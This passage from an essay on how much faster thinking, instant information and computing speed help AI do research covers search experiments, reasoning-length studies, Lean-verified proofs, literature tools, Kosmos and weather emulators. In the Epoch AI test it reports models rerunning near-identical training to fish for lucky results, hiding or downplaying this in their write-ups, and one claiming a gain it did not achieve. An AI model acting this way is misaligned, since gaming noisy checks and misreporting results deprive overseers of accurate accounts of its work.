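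AI research provides some real values of q and n, because a training run ends with a score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to the researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for training a small language model. In two days it found about 20 helpful changes that Karpathy had not found by hand, and together they cut the training time by about 11%. The success rate was nearly 3%, so 24 attempts would give an even chance of finding at least one helpful change.

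*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a large search that produced a small gain. Two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. They cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%. People had already worked hard on this sort of problem. In the related contest for training time, 77 successive records have reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4.

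Search did far better on a less studied problem. Anthropic had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score runs from 0, for a student no better than its teacher, to 1, for a student as good as one trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The gap is partly due to nine agents working around the clock against two people, but it also gives a fair picture of what speed can achieve when a program can score every idea.

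### Accuracy and thinking time

Longer reasoning also improves answers, at a falling rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that it credits to Snell and colleagues (2024):

accuracy ≈ a · log(tokens) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Under this rule each doubling of the number of tokens adds the same amount to accuracy. Thinking 300 times as long is a little over eight doublings. If one doubling adds three percentage points, 300 times as much thought adds about 25. The rule cannot hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, and the guide notes that each task has a budget of tokens beyond which the returns fall off sharply.

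*GIM* (2026) measured the gain from more thinking on a test that mixes several mental abilities. Many models let the user choose how much they think before answering, so the same model can take the test at low, medium, high and extra-high settings. The results are in logits, a scale on which a gain of 0.42 would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to about 60%.

| Type of question | Gain from low to medium | Gain from medium to high |
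|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Satisfying constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Logic, arithmetic and handling several constraints at once kept improving with more thought, while the gains on spatial questions soon became small. Questions about world knowledge also gained only 0.12 to 0.13 at the second step, which is unsurprising because reasoning cannot retrieve a fact that the model never stored. For GPT 5.4 Pro, near the top of the ranking, going from high to extra-high added 0.012, too small to distinguish from zero.

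Performance on some tasks levels off much sooner. *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026) tested versions of Google's Gemini on describing what was happening in videos. Scores were much higher with an average of 366 thinking tokens than with 105, only slightly higher again with 718, and a little lower with 1,021. The early plateau is clear, but the exact turning point means little because the comparison mixes two models.

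Too much thinking can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how models' answers changed as their reasoning grew longer and found that longer reasoning was sometimes associated with abandoning a correct answer. Reasoning for 8,000 tokens takes about 16 times as much computation as reasoning for 500, and a model that cannot tell when it is right may use the extra tokens to reason its way to a wrong answer.

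### Proofs of open conjectures

Faster thinking is most useful for discovery in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof with near certainty. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program verifies that each step follows by rule from earlier ones. An AI can therefore try any number of unlikely ideas without anyone having to trust it.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes results in 2026 that went far beyond what most mathematicians expected. In May an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that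 he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are spread out.

Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof of the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A person reading one line a second without a break would have needed more than six months to read it. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools first confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and separate programs then checked the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude has since shortened the proof to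 76,000 lines.

These numbers measure only the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts, so n in the formula is unknown. The blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's own account, which does not read like a description of blind search. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. An older proof of a related theorem depends on counting some zeros several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating this with a long chain of transformations known as theta lifts. The chain would have a thousand links for a sum over a million numbers. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

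Speed alone does not explain this well. Suppose Claude's reasoning ran at 300 times the speed of speech, roughly the rate of the fastest service for a large open model in the spring. One line of thought running nonstop for six weeks would then equal about 35 years of talking. Mathematicians had already spent far more than 35 years on the problem. Either Claude followed a great many lines of thought in parallel, or its ideas suited the problem better than most people's, or both.

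An earlier result hints at the second possibility. In October, OpenAI's model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), said the proof was built largely from things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Holding more ideas in mind at once is closer to Bostrom's "quality" than to his "speed". Vinge's dog seems the wrong comparison for systems that can prove what mathematicians could not.

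A checker also helps in training models. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt problems repeatedly, then adjust its parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. Repeated attempts at one problem raise n, and training on the results raises q for the next. This turns fast computation into better thinking, a modest, present-day version of Bostrom's indirect reach. It works best where a program can score the attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

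Commentators disagree about how far the success in mathematics will carry over to other tasks. Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. *Understanding AI* suggests that the ability might not generalise much beyond mathematics and code, so a system that could settle the hardest conjectures might still struggle to plan a wedding.

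### Research with a slow or noisy checker

Epoch AI's test of October 2026 comes close to what Yudkowsky has in mind, and the models did badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen SDPO.

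Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the part that counted under the rules achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

This task also had an automatic score, so the lack of a checker cannot explain the failure. Unlike in Lean, each check required a compute-intensive training run and gave a noisy result. Both models exploited the noise by rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the best result. On average, the best of ten identical runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even though the method is no better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. A person had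 to go through the work to discover that the repeated attempts had selected for luck.

Knowing the idea in advance did not solve the problem either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen SDPO in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. The models had trouble carrying out the idea well, not just thinking of it. The test covers only one human invention. Owen and Bye also note that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

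When no program can score the result, extra time may go unused. For Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. They knew an AI had done the work, which may have biased them, but the agents' logs also support the rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, based on poor or artificial data, and never really changed course. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent, so faster agents would have stopped sooner.

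### How long a task models can sustain

Giving up early and losing track of the task are failures that show up on long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures them with the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so the model's own speed does not affect the measure. The horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

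Even a model with a 24-hour horizon would finish tasks of that length only half the time, so no one could rely on it for a day's work. If we assume, for simplicity, that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour's worth of work, the model would finish 80% of tasks lasting just under eight hours, and 99% only of those under about 21 minutes. Thinking faster brings the mistake sooner without making it less likely. A checker that can pick out a successful attempt would help here too, since five independent attempts at a 24-hour task would give a 97% chance of at least one success.

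The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the recent gains on long tasks represent real progress.

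METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic test. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

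Figures from inside a laboratory are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The two sets of figures measure different things, and both are rising. However quickly the agents worked, though, they still failed at most of OpenAI's tasks that would take a researcher more than two hours.

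## What fast calculation and instant information add when people already have computers

Under Premise 3, a general AI has instant access to information as well as faster thought, and many versions of the argument also include fast arithmetic. Scientists already get fast arithmetic and instant information from computers. An engineer testing a wing design runs the airflow simulation on a supercomputer, and a chemist who needs a boiling point finds it online in seconds. An AI doing the same work would run the same simulation and search the same database, so the fair comparison is between a person with a computer and an AI with a computer.

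### The hand-over between thought and machine

The AI's remaining advantage is in the time between calculations, when a person has to type an instruction, read the output and decide what to do about it. At ten keystrokes a second, a fast typist needs 15 seconds for a 150-character command. Reading a 4,000-token report at 10 tokens a second takes almost seven minutes, though an experienced person would skim it. The speed of human behaviour, which Zheng and Meister estimate at about 10 bits per second, limits all of these steps. A language model running at 43 tokens a second, the median speed for Kimi K2.6 in the spring, writes the same command in about one second, and a fast service can read the report in a few seconds.

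An AI also works without breaks. A person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so a system that runs around the clock has more than four times as much working time, even if it thinks no faster. Sotala adds that a digital mind need not suffer from boredom, fatigue or procrastination. Software can still give up early, like the research agents that stopped with more than half of their budget unused.

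### A hundred cycles of trial and revision

Much research done on computers repeats a cycle of proposing a change, running a test, reading the result and revising. Suppose a project takes 100 cycles, and a person needs 10 minutes for each revision while an AI needs 10 seconds. The project takes 100 times as long as one revision and one test together.

| Length of each test | Person | AI | Speedup |
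|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16.7 hours | 18 minutes | 55 |
| 1 minute | 18.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 9.4 |
| 10 minutes | 33.3 hours | 16.9 hours | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 4.9 days | 4.2 days | 1.2 |
| 1 day | 100.7 days | 100.0 days | 1.007 |

The AI revises 60 times faster than the person in every row, but the whole project speeds up by nearly that much only when each test takes about a second. Once a test takes as long as the person's revision, even an AI that revised instantly could at most halve the total time. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because the AI doesn't shorten the test.

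The table's figures are for a person who never sleeps. Someone working eight hours a day would finish the one-second tests on the third day, about 49 hours after starting, which makes the AI about 160 times faster. With day-long tests, someone who takes weekends off can start only five a week and finishes after 138 days. Nearly all of the AI's lead in that case comes from working at weekends, and a laboratory could get the same benefit from a weekend rota.

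*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes fields at both ends of the table. In mathematics and program search (the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve), checking a candidate costs almost nothing and is often instant. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

Ten seconds per revision may be optimistic for agents doing real research. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, AI agents ran whole studies with human participants. Analysing the data took an average of 72 cycles and eight and a half hours, or about seven minutes per cycle, including the time spent running code. A study took about 17 hours from first idea to manuscript, while people typically need weeks or months. But the 17 hours exclude collecting data from participants, which faster thinking would not shorten.

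### Why a language model should use a calculator

A language model runs on chips that calculate extremely fast, but it cannot use that speed directly for arithmetic. When it reasons through a multiplication, it writes out the steps in tokens. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit products plus the additions. If that comes to 1,000 tokens, a model running at 43 tokens a second needs 23 seconds. A processor does the same multiplication in a few billionths of a second. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, with about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so writing each token of the working takes about 64 billion operations.

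The model can also make mistakes when it writes out its working. If the multiplication has 200 steps and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip, the answer will be wrong 18% of the time. Calling a program takes the model about a second, most of it spent writing the instruction, and the result is exact.

An AI model's calculations are exact only for the instructions it wrote, and those can be wrong. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that analyses biomedical data by writing and running code, and searches the literature for context. In early runs on data about Alzheimer's disease, the system treated blank cells as zeros, so it counted people with no brain scan on record as having a negative one. It also counted duplicate records as separate people. Roberts and colleagues ran the analysis ten times, found the errors, and fixed them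 by rewriting their instructions and cleaning the data. The final version agreed with an analysis that people had done independently. OpenScientist completes such work in minutes instead of weeks or months, but this does not include the time people spend checking it.

### Where a model's information comes from

An AI can draw on its trained weights, its context window, or outside sources it searches. These roughly correspond to a person's memory, the pages open on their desk, and the library.

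Recalling something from a language model's weights is the closest thing to instant access, because it adds no delay beyond the time it takes to write the answer, about 23 milliseconds per token at 43 tokens a second. But the weights hold nothing from after the training data ends, and the model can't look up documents in them word for word. It reconstructs what it learned, and where it learned little, it may produce something that only looks right. Citations make this easy to measure. *AskChem* (2026) describes a system that bases its answers about chemistry on published papers. In its evaluation, 88.3% of the DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers) given without retrieval led to a real record. With AskChem's retrieval, all of them did, though a working DOI can still belong to a paper that does not support the claim.

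The context window is the text a model can use as it works, including the question, any documents and its own earlier steps. The delay is the time the model takes to process that text, which was at most about five seconds for the 10,000-token request in the Cerebras test.

When language models have a text in their context window, their errors are mostly errors of judgement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on the full text of 102 papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. All 201 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were word for word, while Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. All three tools correctly identified the 18 papers that discuss the plume substantially, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the other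 84, which mention it only in passing, as substantial discussions.

Retrieval means searching files or the web and loading the results into the context window. A file on the same computer loads in milliseconds and a web page usually within a second or so, but a thorough search takes many queries and a lot of reading. Retrieval can greatly improve answers. In *OpenScholar* (2024), experts compared AI answers to research questions with answers written by other experts. They preferred GPT-4o's answers in 31% of comparisons when it had no retrieval, and in 70% when it used OpenScholar's retrieval.

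Retrieval usually fails by missing relevant material. Al Kalbani and colleagues also tested whether five AI tools could find the 102 papers themselves. The best found 42, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57. The benchmark was the list people had compiled using ordinary search engines, so the human score was 102 by definition. The scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes a similar weakness in an older kind of tool, which analyses the meaning of medical text. These tools found only 40% of what they should have, although 88% of what they returned was relevant.

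### Discoveries from published papers

Fast reading could lead to discoveries as well as quick answers, because two published facts can imply a third that nobody has noticed. In the classic case, from 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold. Twenty-five articles supported the claim that fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, and another 34 described how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. The articles' citations did not reveal the connection, and nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help.

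Physicians then tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quoted the researchers' early conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The hypothesis drawn from published papers was a good one, but a trial was needed to show whether it was true.

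At 15 minutes each, Swanson's 59 articles take less than 15 hours to read. The hard part was thinking to combine the two subjects. A collection of 1,500 papers contains about 1.1 million pairs, far more than anyone could consider one by one, so fast reading and a large memory should help a great deal. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its Co-Scientist as a tool for connecting disparate facts in this way. The system generates hypotheses, debates them and develops the better ones.

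The best-documented system of this kind is Kosmos, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues introduced for the company Edison Scientific in *Kosmos* (2025). A scientist supplies a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks for agents that analyse data or search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. The record lets a run continue long after the material would have overflowed a single context window. In up to 12 hours, an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, or about one every 29 seconds.

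One of its findings resembles Swanson's. In data from mice, Kosmos found that certain neurons make fewer flippases with age. These proteins keep a particular fatty molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. Earlier papers had shown that the same molecule on the outside marks a cell for removal by the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that this explains why these neurons are among the first to suffer in Alzheimer's disease. Human data showed a similar decline, which supports the idea but doesn't prove that the decline causes the damage.

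Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined or interpreted the two. That last figure is rough because it appears to be 11 out of 19 statements, but it is still a poor result for the step that led to Swanson's discovery.

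Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar gap when Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each wrote a synthesis of the 102 papers. Two experts scored the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. Scores for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5, and one expert called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". The experts disagreed most about Claude Code's text, which received 4.2 for insight from one and 2.5 from the other. The lack of insight was partly due to the instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward good interpretation.

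The time Kosmos saves is harder to establish. If a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis, the 1,500 papers and 166 analyses in a run would take about 707 hours, or 4.1 working months, which makes Kosmos 59 times faster. But few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question, so the calculation includes reading that a person would have skipped. Seven research groups gave a higher estimate of a run's value, averaging 6.1 months. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, call such estimates "intrinsically suspect". Their better evidence is that three of the findings had already taken people about four months each. They also warn that Kosmos often pursues unproductive leads, and say they run it several times on the same goal, at $200 a run.

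The reader then has to find the errors. A typical run produces 75 to 100 claims, of which 15 to 21 would be wrong at the measured rate. If a specialist needs half an hour to check each of 100 claims, checking adds 50 hours to the 12-hour run, and the speedup falls from 59 to about 11. Cutting the run to one hour would raise the speedup only to 14.

People still have to test the hypotheses that Kosmos produces. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of them, about radiation and cancer, by comparing each with random alternatives. The hypothesis that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how cells respond to radiation failed, because 76% of random sets of five genes correlated with the response at least as strongly. A single gene, CDO1, predicted a different response far better, with fewer than one random gene in 200 matching it. The result was uncertain for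 the third hypothesis, a set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer, which beat about 98% of random sets on one measure but only about 63% on another. Three cases are too few to establish a success rate.

Newer systems have much higher throughput. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* describes otto-SR, which specialises in systematic reviews, the exhaustive surveys of evidence that guide medicine. Its developers report completing 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, a speedup of more than 500 if a work-month is 174 hours. Reviewing suits such a system well because the same questions apply to thousands of papers, and copies of the system can read them in parallel.

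### Gaps and errors in the published record

An AI that had read everything ever published would still lack unpublished results. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an effect by luck. On average one of them will, and if only that one publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures. Some unpublished results are in company files. Edison Scientific has an agreement to use Kosmos on the internal data of the drug company Pfizer, which Edison's chief executive, Sam Rodriques, describes as decades of evidence about "what works and what doesn't work in human biology". Kosmos benefits from this data because Pfizer granted access, and a competitor's AI would lack it however fast it ran.

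Access also limits the use of published work. When Al Kalbani and colleagues logged two of their tools in to a university library, Codex found 82 of the 102 papers instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The American Meteorological Society makes its papers free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so the tool found none of the 11 there. Some older papers in another journal exist online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match.

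Several other papers among the 102 wrongly describe the plume as moist, when it is a layer of warm, dry air above a moist one. One of the AI syntheses repeated the mistake. Counting how many papers agree does not solve this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system must distinguish consensus from repetition, because several papers that analyse the same dataset are not independent evidence. NotebookLM's synthesis reported an "absolute consensus" even though the instructions forbade such claims without proof.

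Invented citations have become rarer in systems that search. None appeared in the five scored searches or the three syntheses, although one did appear in a search that the researchers excluded from scoring. False attributions are harder to spot. NotebookLM's synthesis gave the wrong source details for both of its direct quotations, one of which came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, not from the article itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns of a subtler error, in which a confident summary merges several papers into a claim found in none of them. Every citation leads to a real paper, so a reader has to open all of them to discover the problem.

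Practical know-how is often never written down. Fable 5 could not match the SDPO training method even with the paper that describes it, and laboratory work depends on many more details that authors leave out or never notice. An AI can use such details only once someone records them. Kosmos worked out that humidity during heating largely determines how well a certain type of solar cell performs, and that the cells fail above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. It could do this because researchers had built special enclosures and measured the air in them while making the cells.

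## Simulation: what more computing speed buys and where it stops

Simulation looks like the most promising of the three kinds of work for a fast machine because so much of it is calculation. Weather forecasting is a good test of Premise 4 because forecasters run large simulations several times a day and learn within days how wrong each one was.

### How a weather simulation works

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), Jacob Carley of the US National Weather Service says these models "chunk everything up over the globe and run forward in time". The models' equations relate how quickly a quantity changes in one place to how much it differs between neighbouring places.

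A single row of cells is enough to show the method. Suppose each cell is 10 km wide, the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second, and each cell is one degree cooler than its western neighbour. In 100 seconds the air moves 1 km, so air from the warmer neighbour replaces a tenth of the air in each cell, and the cell warms by a tenth of a degree. In general,

new temperature = old temperature + (u·Δt/Δx) × (western neighbour's temperature − old temperature)

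where u is the wind speed, Δt the length of the time step and Δx the width of a cell. The computer applies the formula to every cell and then starts again from the new temperatures. A real model does this in three dimensions for many quantities that affect one another. It also has approximate formulas, called parameterisations, for clouds, turbulence and anything else too small for the grid. Many processors can work on different cells at once, but none of them can begin the next step without its neighbours' results from the current one. The steps are serial work.

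The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many forecasters regard as the best physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its grid points are about 9 km apart on 137 levels (Kocsis and Baran, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) gives 6.6 million points per level, which makes about 900 million in total. The equivalent global model at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can occupy tens of thousands of processors for two and a half hours per forecast.

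### The price of finer detail

Smaller cells capture more of the weather but require much more computation. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time step must also be halved to keep u·Δt/Δx in the formula above from exceeding one. Otherwise the air would cross more than a whole cell in a single step, and the errors would grow until the results were meaningless. The total work is therefore 16 times as great. In general, a grid f times finer takes f^4 times the work, so a computer s times faster can run a grid only s^(1/4) times finer in the same time.

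Some simulations need far more computing power still. To describe a group of interacting quantum particles exactly, each with two possible states, a computer must store a number for every combination of their states. Each added particle doubles the number of combinations. Thirty particles need about a billion numbers, and a computer that can handle 30 would have to be a million times more powerful to handle 50. The number of possible settings for a row of on–off switches also doubles with each added switch, so trying them all becomes impractical in the same way.

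| Speedup | How much finer the grid | Spacing, starting from 9 km | Extra elements, if each one doubles the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 times | 4.5 km | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 times | 1.6 km | 10 |
| 1 million | 32 times | 280 m | 20 |
| 10 million | 56 times | 160 m | 23 |

The last row uses Bostrom's ratio of processor speed to neuron speed. It would allow a grid 56 times finer, with cells of 160 metres, which can represent individual thunderstorms in detail. That would be a great scientific gain, but the grid would still miss most of the turbulence in the air, whose smallest eddies are around a millimetre across. Shrinking the cells from 9 km to a millimetre would take about 7 × 10^27 times as much computation, so some parameterisations will be necessary at any foreseeable speed.

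Adding processors doesn't fully solve the problem either. With eight times as many processors, a model with cells half as wide can finish each step in the same time as before, but it has to take twice as many steps, so the forecast takes twice as long. Finer simulations therefore add serial work as well as parallel work, whereas Gustafson's reply to Amdahl assumed that a bigger problem adds mostly parallel work. Engineers can reduce the number of steps by using methods that remain stable over longer ones, as the IFS does, but only up to a point. Molecular dynamics, which simulates molecules by computing the forces on their atoms, has the same problem with far shorter steps.

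Forecasters usually reduce computation by using fine grids only where they need them. In November 2026, NOAA put into service a new physics-based model with 3 km cells for forecasting thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods (NOAA, 2026). It covers only North America and the surrounding waters.

### Emulators that learn from past weather

A learned emulator is a machine-learning model trained on simulations or observations to give similar results with far less computation. It does this by skipping most of the simulation's steps. ECMWF has run one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS since February 2025.

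In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report training the model mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model to give a value at every grid point. Using data from 1979 to 2022, AIFS learned to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. The team then trained it on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, which are similar estimates used to start each daily forecast. In this second phase, AIFS forecast up to three days ahead from its own output, which trained it to handle its own errors. The training took about three days.

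AIFS takes 60 steps of six hours each to forecast 15 days. A jet stream of 100 metres a second would cross a 9 km cell in 90 seconds, so a physics-based forecast of the same length would need 14,400 steps under the simple scheme above. A network can take six-hour steps because it has learned what usually follows a given pattern and doesn't have to track the air's movement in between.

ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble version, operational since July 2025, produces forecasts over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 51, varied slightly to show the range of possible weather.) The ensemble version is also up to 20% better on some measures, including surface temperature.

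The energy saving is so much larger than the speedup because the IFS already divides its work among many processors, while AIFS needs about two and a half minutes on a single A100 chip for a ten-day forecast. The contrast is similar for NOAA's first operational emulator, the AIGFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that it uses 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based model, a saving of more than 300 times, but is only four times faster. An AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes. So far, emulators have reduced the computing resources a forecast needs much more than the time it takes, although MeriTalk's *NOAA Moves Weather Prediction Supercomputing to Google Cloud* reports that NOAA expects its next generation to produce forecasts in seconds.

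Part of the saving comes from computing less detail. AIFS has a 31 km grid with 542,080 points on each of 14 levels, or about 7.6 million cells, less than a hundredth as many as the IFS. NOAA's ensemble emulator runs at the same resolution as the physics-based ensemble it imitates and needs 9% of the computing resources, a considerable 11-fold saving but far less than 300-fold.

### What the emulators still need from physics

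AIFS cannot begin a forecast without the IFS, the physics-based system that produces its starting state. The IFS does this through data assimilation, combining a previous short forecast with about 60 million quality-controlled observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025).

The dependence became clear when ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that the existing version of AIFS made errors up to 20% larger in temperature near the ground when it started from the upgraded system's analyses. These analyses differed from the ones AIFS had been trained on, though they were not worse. ECMWF retrained AIFS and introduced the new version on the same day as the IFS upgrade. NOAA's emulators are similarly dependent. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing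 power*, Jacobs reports that Daryl Kleist of NOAA attributes much of their improvement to training on analyses, most of which came from physics-based models.

Whether AIFS or the IFS forecasts better depends on the quantity. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts AIFS's errors 5 to 15% below those of the IFS for most variables, and its better rain forecasts give up to a day of extra warning. Kocsis and Baran found the reverse for wind speed ten metres above the ground. They compared 50 forecasts a day from each ensemble with measurements at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, and the IFS was substantially better at every range from one to 15 days ahead. Correcting both systems statistically from their past errors removed much of the difference, leaving the IFS ahead mainly at short range. AIFS's coarse grid probably accounts for some of its deficit,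 because its forecast for a station comes from the nearest grid point, which can be some 20 km away.

Combining AI emulators with physics-based models often gives the best results. One of the AI models NOAA introduced in December 2025 pools 31 forecasts from the emulator with 31 from the physics-based ensemble. The pool consistently beats either set alone, though its forecasts of hurricane strength are worse than those of the physics-based set. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes a closer combination, in which the IFS computes the details while a correction pulls its large-scale patterns towards an AI forecast. The hybrid beat both the IFS and AIFS for wind near the ground. For temperature, it improved on the IFS, but AIFS remained well ahead of both.

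Emulators are also catching up in spatial detail. Google's latest, introduced in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), has a grid of 0.1 degrees (about 11 km) for surface variables. It takes in satellite images directly but still also needs an analysis from a physics-based system.

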